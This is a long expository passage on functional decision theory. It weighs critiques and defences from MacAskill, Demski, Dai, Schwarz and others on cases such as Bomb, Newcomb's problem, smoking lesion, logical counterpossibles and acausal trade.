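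One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle could apply when she is only nearly certain.

From the prior, though, Left looks like the better policy. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing B dollars:

- A policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb costs 10⁻²⁴ × B on average.
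- A policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs almost exactly $100.

Left is better unless B is more than 10²⁶ dollars. If B is a billion dollars, a policy of taking Left costs a millionth of a billionth of a dollar on average.

MacAskill doesn't need to dispute this calculation, because he thinks it no longer applies once the agent has seen the bomb. The probability of 10⁻²⁴ described her prospects before then. She is not in one of the cases where the predictor was right, so she cannot save the $100 she would have saved there.

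### Judging the choice by the prior

Demski defends taking Left by the standard he recommends for UDT, which is expected utility according to the problem's prior. By that standard, he says, CDT and EDT fail in Bomb. He compares the person who complains about Left to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Vaniver, a commenter from MIRI, compares the complaint to calling plane passengers morons because their plane crashed.

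These comparisons leave out the most important feature of Bomb, which is that the agent can still take Right after she learns the bad news. The gambler and the passengers have no choice left by then. One can think that she should now drop the policy without thinking that she was foolish to adopt it.

Vaniver also gave an example that doesn't have this fault. A good predictor offers someone a bet on a fair coin, paying $2 if he wins and costing him $1 if he loses. Either side can back out after the toss, but the predictor will pay only if she predicts that he would have paid had he lost. If he loses, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that he should keep his dollar, since nothing else depends on it by then. But people who would pay average $0.50 per bet, while people who would back out make nothing.

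Several commenters pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver, because the hitchhiker in the city has no uncertainty left and would be $1,000 better off keeping the money. Yet people who would refuse to pay usually die in the desert. The example shows that the principle is not the neutral starting point MacAskill wanted, but it doesn't refute him, because he is willing to say that refusing is the right act.

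The two cases also differ in a way that could matter to someone undecided. Almost everyone who pays the driver is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, whereas an agent who sees the bomb and takes Left has gained nothing from her policy and dies because of it. One could consistently pay the driver and take Right, on the view that an agent should keep to a policy only if it has helped her. Neither FDT nor Guaranteed Payoffs makes this distinction.

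MacAskill has another objection to using the prior. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He says that she should still choose avocado if she goes by her prior. Demski has a good answer. An agent uses the prior to rank policies, and "take whichever turns out to taste better" ranks above "take avocado whatever happens". Following the best policy usually gives the same result as updating on the evidence. The results differ only in special cases such as Bomb, where the policy affects what the agent is likely to see.

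Demski adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. If someone described Bomb only as a choice between burning and paying $100, with no predictor, an FDT agent would pay. With the predictor included, the description already includes probabilities for other outcomes, and he thinks it is legitimate to count those outcomes. But the verdict then depends on which earlier moment is treated as the start of the problem. Vaniver answered that it should be the "natural" one, but that is too vague to identify the moment.

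One commenter thought that people reject Left only because they reason badly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The fine makes the example less upsetting, but an FDT agent still chooses to lose $1,000 when she could lose $100, so the conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs remains.

### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai noticed that *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb in Left, she will take Left, as anyone would. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a one-in-10²⁴ mistake. The real agent's response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so a UDT agent takes Right, and the case is no objection to UDT.

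If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, the real agent can't be certain which of the two she is, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. A commenter argued that she should then take Left, because she is almost certainly the simulation. The simulated agent always sees a bomb, and the real one almost never does if her policy is to take Left. The same commenter thought she should take Right if the predictor had used some other method and she knew the prediction. Demski's standard doesn't justify that exception as long as the prediction still depends on how she would respond to a bomb.

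Dai thinks one version of the argument succeeds against UDT. Suppose the agent is selfish in the ordinary human way and cares about what happens to her, the person now looking at the bomb. If she is in a simulation, it ends as soon as she chooses, so nothing is at stake for her. If she is real, Left will kill her. So she should take Right. A UDT agent can't reason like this because she assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me", so in effect she has to care about her copies.

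Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said that she could answer that she had made no such commitment. He didn't know how to rebut this without showing that selfish values of this kind are mistaken. He thought the problem mattered less for AI systems, since it makes little sense to give them selfish values.

This seems the most useful reply in the thread because it explains why intelligent people disagree so sharply about Bomb. Someone who cares equally about every version of herself can see choosing Left as accepting a tiny risk for a nearly certain saving. Someone who cares about the person in front of the bomb can't see it that way, and FDT contains no argument that she should change what she cares about.

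### What the theories judge

MacAskill thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing a criterion of rightness, which determines which act is right, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises and never calculating consequences.

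MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which theory would bring an agent the most utility if she followed it, which is a question about procedures. They ask, for instance, which theory one would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that it depends on the world she lives in, and that if people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He adds that the best procedure would be a collection of simple rules of thumb rather than CDT, EDT or FDT, whose calculations no human brain could carry out at every moment.

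His alternative is to apply CDT to everything, including acts, dispositions and rules. On this "global" CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act while being a cooperator is the right way to be, if others can recognise cooperators or the dilemma will recur. He says the same about the hitchhiker and blackmail. It follows that a disposition to take Left in Bomb would also be right for someone who could acquire it before the prediction, although taking Left would still be wrong.

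Demski replies that global CDT can assess, among other things, an algorithm's output on a given input. If changing that output also changes what the predictor's simulation does, then "Left" is the best output in Bomb even by MacAskill's method. The two views may then agree on how to build an agent and disagree only on whether to call her act right. But the agent in front of the boxes wants to know what to do, and under global CDT the best act differs from the one the best disposition would produce.

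Schwarz's CDT agent with pride or concern for others would avoid this split, but how much she needs of either varies greatly between cases. As the hitchhiker, she will pay the driver if she values keeping her word at more than $1,000, which takes only ordinary decency. To refuse in Mechanical Blackmail, she must mind giving in more than losing $999,000, and to refuse to pay $1, she must mind giving in almost as much as ruin. Only an extreme personality would therefore match FDT in the blackmail cases. Schwarz can accept this, since he thinks paying the $1 is correct.

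Demski also argues that CDT and EDT agents would not endorse their own theories. If they could choose a procedure for later problems, they would prefer FDT in many of the cases above, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts, so a theory that separates the three contains a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares qualify the claim for CDT. A CDT agent would change how she handles future predictions but would keep two-boxing when the prediction had already been made, so she would not become a full FDT agent. They also report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way. MacAskill holds that a criterion of rightness need not recommend that anyone follow it, so failing to do so is not a defect. Self-endorsement also can't be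 enough to vindicate a theory, because an agent who always picks the first option alphabetically will choose "keep this rule" over "switch to another".

A proposal from July 2026 accepts MacAskill's distinction and defends FDT's advice, but drops the claim that FDT is a theory of rational choice. It renames the subject "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that committing oneself in advance can be beneficial. The proposal therefore recommends making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes Left in Bomb. She takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self, and need not believe that burning to death is the rational choice or that she can change the past.

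This reframing makes FDT's advice easier to understand, and it fits Schwarz's view that a bound agent carries out a plan. But it gives someone who reaches the boxes without having made the commitment no reason to take Left, and that is the person Dai could not answer. FDT tells her to take Left anyway. The proposal's author admits that whether anyone could keep such a commitment if it meant dying is an empirical question, and thinks the reframing fails in the end because the metaphysical questions can't be avoided. The reframing also still requires some way to work out which predictions, and which other agents' choices, depend on the commitment.

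## When another agent's choice depends on one's own

An FDT agent works out which predictions and other agents' choices vary with her own choice by using a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

### Calculators, lesions and predictors

Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one of them display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if their designs differ. She can't be certain, because a cosmic ray might have disrupted a circuit. Neither calculator affects the other. They probably share some history, but the match doesn't require it. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

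An FDT agent ignores coincidental correlations. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The agent does take ordinary causation into account, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever the Paris calculator displays, a different answer would have led to a different note.

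The smoking lesion problem shows why the distinction matters. In their version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, as do 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer $1,000,000. As in Newcomb's problem, something her act can't influence determines whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure thousand.

Yudkowsky argued that the two problems must nevertheless differ, because a CDT agent would treat them differently if she could bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, since that makes the million more likely, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, since that wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to subjunctive dependence, since the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't.

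### The graph that nobody can derive

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to give the FDT agent an operator that supposes a logical sentence to be true and revises all her probabilities to fit. They couldn't define one, so they give her a graph of logical dependencies instead. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer a graph of logical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In their examples, they draw the arrow from the function to the prediction themselves, so their calculations show only what follows if the arrow belongs there.

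They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjectures are true. An FDT agent who has worked out that she will one-box already knows that taking both boxes is impossible, and she still has to say what would happen if she did.

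Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing something impossible. Mathematicians do this when they disprove a claim by deriving a contradiction from it, and they accept whatever follows from the claim. But everything follows from a contradiction, so an FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if her function returned "two boxes", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

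Her probabilities would also become incoherent. While supposing a different output, she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since an agent who was unsure whether 0 = 1 couldn't calculate anything. But arithmetic entails the function's actual output, so she would be certain of the axioms and also certain that something they entail is false, which violates the laws of probability.

It is also unclear what she should hold fixed. Suppose FDT returns one act in this problem and another in a different problem. If she imagines a different output here, the output in the other problem might stay the same or change too. Schwarz points out that if it changes, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

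He wonders why she can't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is possible. But she might treat this supposition as evidence about herself. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that FDT would then become a version of EDT. Being the kind of agent who smokes is evidence of having the lesion, so she would not smoke.

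### Joyce's theorem

These problems affect one of Yudkowsky and Soares's more ambitious claims for FDT, that James Joyce's 1999 representation theorem covers it. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Such theorems give decision theorists a reason to accept a rule without relying on their intuitions about particular cases. Joyce's theorem covers several theories because it leaves open how an agent should suppose that she performs an act.

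Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires that supposing an act produce a coherent set of probabilities in which that act has probability 1. *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, which credits Joyce with unifying the theories, states this requirement, and Gallow describes Joyce's method in the same way in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

FDT seems to break both parts of the restriction. The conflict with arithmetic makes the probabilities incoherent, and in blackmail cases the act doesn't get probability 1. If an agent supposes that her function returns "refuse" when she sees a demand, the demand will probably never come, so she will probably never refuse anything. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing has a probability of only 0.0009.

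A defender could fix the second fault by applying the theorem to outputs instead of acts, since the output being supposed does get probability 1, but the incoherence would remain. Schwarz regards a representation theorem as optional, so lacking one doesn't refute FDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that they have one.

### Whether other theories have the same problem

Demski partly answers the charge of incoherence by appealing to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that doesn't require certainty about everything that known facts entail. An agent who uses it can be unsure what her own function returns. But Demski adds that researchers have so far got only a kind of evidential conditional from it, which behaves like FDT in some problems but is closer in spirit to EDT.

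Researchers have also built small formal models. MIRI's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes one approach that uses graphs and another that uses proof search. Demski's favourite example is modal UDT, in which what the agent can prove determines what counts as possible. The agent is deterministic and will do only one thing, but it still has a well-defined set of possible worlds to compare. Demski thinks such models suggest that "there's something there", though he finds it awkward to call modal UDT an example of FDT because it doesn't use graphs of functions. The models don't provide a graph for a person facing a human predictor.

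Another defence is that CDT is no better off, because a CDT agent also starts with a graph she has been given. Demski takes this argument from Yudkowsky's earlier work. He adds that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers. He also made a stronger claim, that CDT needs suppositions about mathematics because physics is mathematics. He withdrew that claim, but not the argument about graphs, after someone objected that one can change the state of a physical system in a model and get a well-defined result.

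That argument has some force. Schwarz says in *Why would you do that?* that his one worry about CDT is how exactly to spell it out. Gallow explains in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals can't allow that the agent could have chosen differently with no law broken and no change to the initial conditions of the universe.

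But a broken law of nature is not a mathematical contradiction, and CDT's uncertainty seldom affects its advice. Gallow shows that the main versions of CDT, by Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce, assign the same values to acts under a few shared assumptions. They all recommend two-boxing. In FDT, the choice between one box and two can depend on a single doubtful arrow.

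Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) resembles FDT only superficially, though a commenter on MacAskill's critique suggested that it defends something similar. It recommends judging an act by what would probably happen if one performed it, even where the act would not cause the outcome. "If you had taken one box" can imply that the predictor would have foreseen the choice, or it can hold the prediction fixed. According to Gallow, causal decision theorists use the second reading, and Hedden's preferred theory is the one that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper held. Hedden varies the act rather than the output of a function, so his theory doesn't supply the missing account.

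### Predictors who run no copy of the agent

Even with a method for handling counterpossibles, one must still decide which systems compute the agent's function. MacAskill points out that a predictor can be accurate without computing anything like that function. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor only asks where people come from. Or perhaps she has painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic Newcomb problems involve predictors of this kind, and that the intuition in favour of one-boxing does not depend on how the predictor works.

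Several commenters replied that two-boxing is correct here, because an English person can't become Scottish by leaving $1,000 behind. EDT may agree, since someone who already knows she is English gets no further evidence about the box from her choice. Demski conceded that FDT seems to two-box more often than one would like, but he doubted that anyone should one-box against such crude methods.

He also suggested that dependence could be partial. Suppose a tenth of Scots two-box for the same reason as the agent, because they all read a certain fairy tale as children. If she had one-boxed, that tenth might have done so too, which would slightly change what a predictor expects of Scots. This is plausible, but "the same reason" is too imprecise for the theory, which needs an exact relation.

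MacAskill also objects to FDT's sharp distinction between lesions and predictors. Suppose that some physical trait makes people likely to one-box and also mechanically causes money to be put in the box. An FDT agent then takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that a person looks for the trait and fills the box for those who have it. If the agent should now one-box, then some tiny change must reverse FDT's recommendation as the observer gradually becomes more sophisticated.

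One commenter denied that adding an observer makes any difference if she only reads a trait that the decision doesn't affect. Demski replied that every theory has such reversals, because a tiny change in value can always push one option ahead of another. His reply works if dependence comes in degrees, because the advice then changes only when the two options are almost equally good. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better as long as the theory counts it as raising the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points ($1,000 / $1,000,000). But if dependence is all or nothing, a tiny change could make a difference of nearly a million dollars, and MacAskill's objection stands.

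### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

In his third objection, MacAskill argues that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the predictor's symbols. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out each sum and gives the negative of the answer. If people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, it does the same sums as ours in a different notation. He thinks nothing in the machine itself settles which reading is right. A looser standard would count too many processes as running the agent's algorithm. If some process in the US economy happened to share the algorithm's structure, the economy would change whenever the agent imagined a different output.

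Demski accepts that a good account must exclude the economy, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding one. For the calculators, a reader of the LessWrong copy of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* proposed a test: two systems match if knowing what one does helps to work out what the other does. The reader imagined twins in a red room and a blue room, whose programming languages differ only in swapping capital and small letters. An FDT agent in the red room can reason as follows:

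1. Suppose that FDT cooperates in her situation.
2. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the calculation leaves it valid, so FDT also cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates.

By the same steps, she infers that if she defects, her twin will too, so she cooperates. This handles the foreign calculator example well, because a change of notation doesn't block the inference. But it relies on an exact symmetry between the twins.

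Bentham's Bulldog concentrates on cases where the other agent is only similar, such as a brother or an almost exact copy. These cases raise the question of whether, if one function had returned something it can't return, a slightly different function would have done so too. An agent could use conditional probabilities to answer this, but would then be using EDT. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help. If a program checked people for the lesion, then damaged the health of those who had it and made them more likely to smoke, the agent would again refuse to smoke. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another defence of FDT from 2026, leaves the question about similar functions to people who know the research better.

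*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a fuller reply. It accepts that FDT as stated relies on counterpossibles and an undefined notion of sameness, and replaces both with a search. The agent first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for processes that match her own under some relabelling of inputs and outputs. She can compare code, try many inputs, or run randomised trials on a predictor. For each match, she finds her best policy, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. She follows that policy only if it beats the CDT option.

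This agent one-boxes if the predictor simulates her, unless she can tell that she isn't in the simulation, and two-boxes if the predictor relies on her nationality. She ignores an accidental match with the economy because she doesn't know how to exploit it. The proposal makes FDT much more definite, but she still has to judge whether two systems agree because they reason alike or only because something like a gene affects both.

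### What acausal trade requires

That judgement decides whether an FDT agent will trade with someone she can't contact. Suppose two agents can each help the other. Helping lowers the helper's utility by 1 unit, and being helped raises the recipient's by 3. Let r be the amount by which an agent's helping raises the probability that she is helped, counting only what her theory allows. Her expected net gain from helping is 3r − 1, which is positive only if r is greater than 1/3.

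Suppose her counterpart is 80% likely to help if she helps and 30% likely to help if she doesn't, a difference of 50 percentage points. Suppose also that 20 of those points arise because the two reason alike, and 30 because similar evolutionary histories made both their species generous.

| Theory | Counted rise (r) | Net gain from helping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0 | −1 | Refuse |
| EDT | 0.5 | +0.5 | Help |
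| FDT | 0.2 | −0.4 | Refuse |

If shared reasoning accounted for 40 of the 50 points, the FDT agent would also help, for a net gain of 0.2. Real correlations may not divide so neatly, and nobody has a general method for dividing them.

Acausal trade therefore doesn't need FDT, and neither does cooperation in the twin dilemma. Cooperation that relies only on correlation is sometimes called evidential cooperation. It needs conditional probabilities, but it doesn't need counterpossibles or a fact about which algorithm anyone runs.

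The EDT agent's 50 points may fall towards 20, however, if she already knows how generous her species has made her, because helping then gives her little more evidence about the other species. If she becomes certain of what her counterpart will do, the figure falls to zero and she refuses to help, just as she two-boxes when both boxes are transparent. An FDT agent can still take the dependence into account, so the choice between the theories matters most when the agents know a great deal about each other.

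A larger benefit makes trade easier under both theories, because r only has to exceed the cost divided by the benefit. If being helped were worth 30, a rise of just over 3 percentage points would be enough. Weak links to many agents can also be enough. If one act of helping raises the probability of help from each of 100 agents by 1 point, it brings one extra helper on average, for a net gain of 2 (a benefit of 3 minus the cost of 1). But the agent must know which of her options corresponds to which of theirs. If her helping goes with their refusing, as with the reversed signs on the foreign calculator, r is negative.

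FDT is hardest to apply when agents differ from each other. Two agents with the same decision theory may still choose differently, because their different beliefs or goals are different inputs to the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory, but this example does not show that any two FDT agents can trade.

Her decision therefore depends on Schwarz's question about what to hold fixed. If imagining a new output for her own problem leaves the outputs for other problems unchanged, she counts no rise and refuses, like a CDT agent. If it changes them, she can trade, but she needs to know by how much. If only a tenth of possible counterparts' choices changed with hers, as in Demski's example of the fairy tale, being helped would have to be worth more than ten times what she gives up by helping.

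In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a partial match between agents can be enough. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer. Suppose the counterpart helps exactly when the agent does if the match is real, and never helps otherwise. The agent should help if the match is more than one-third likely to be real. But she can't inspect the code of someone she can't contact, or test inputs on them. The author expects agents often to find no match and fall back on CDT. To help a distant stranger, she would have to argue for a probability above one-third from general knowledge of how minds develop. Otherwise, she would refuse.
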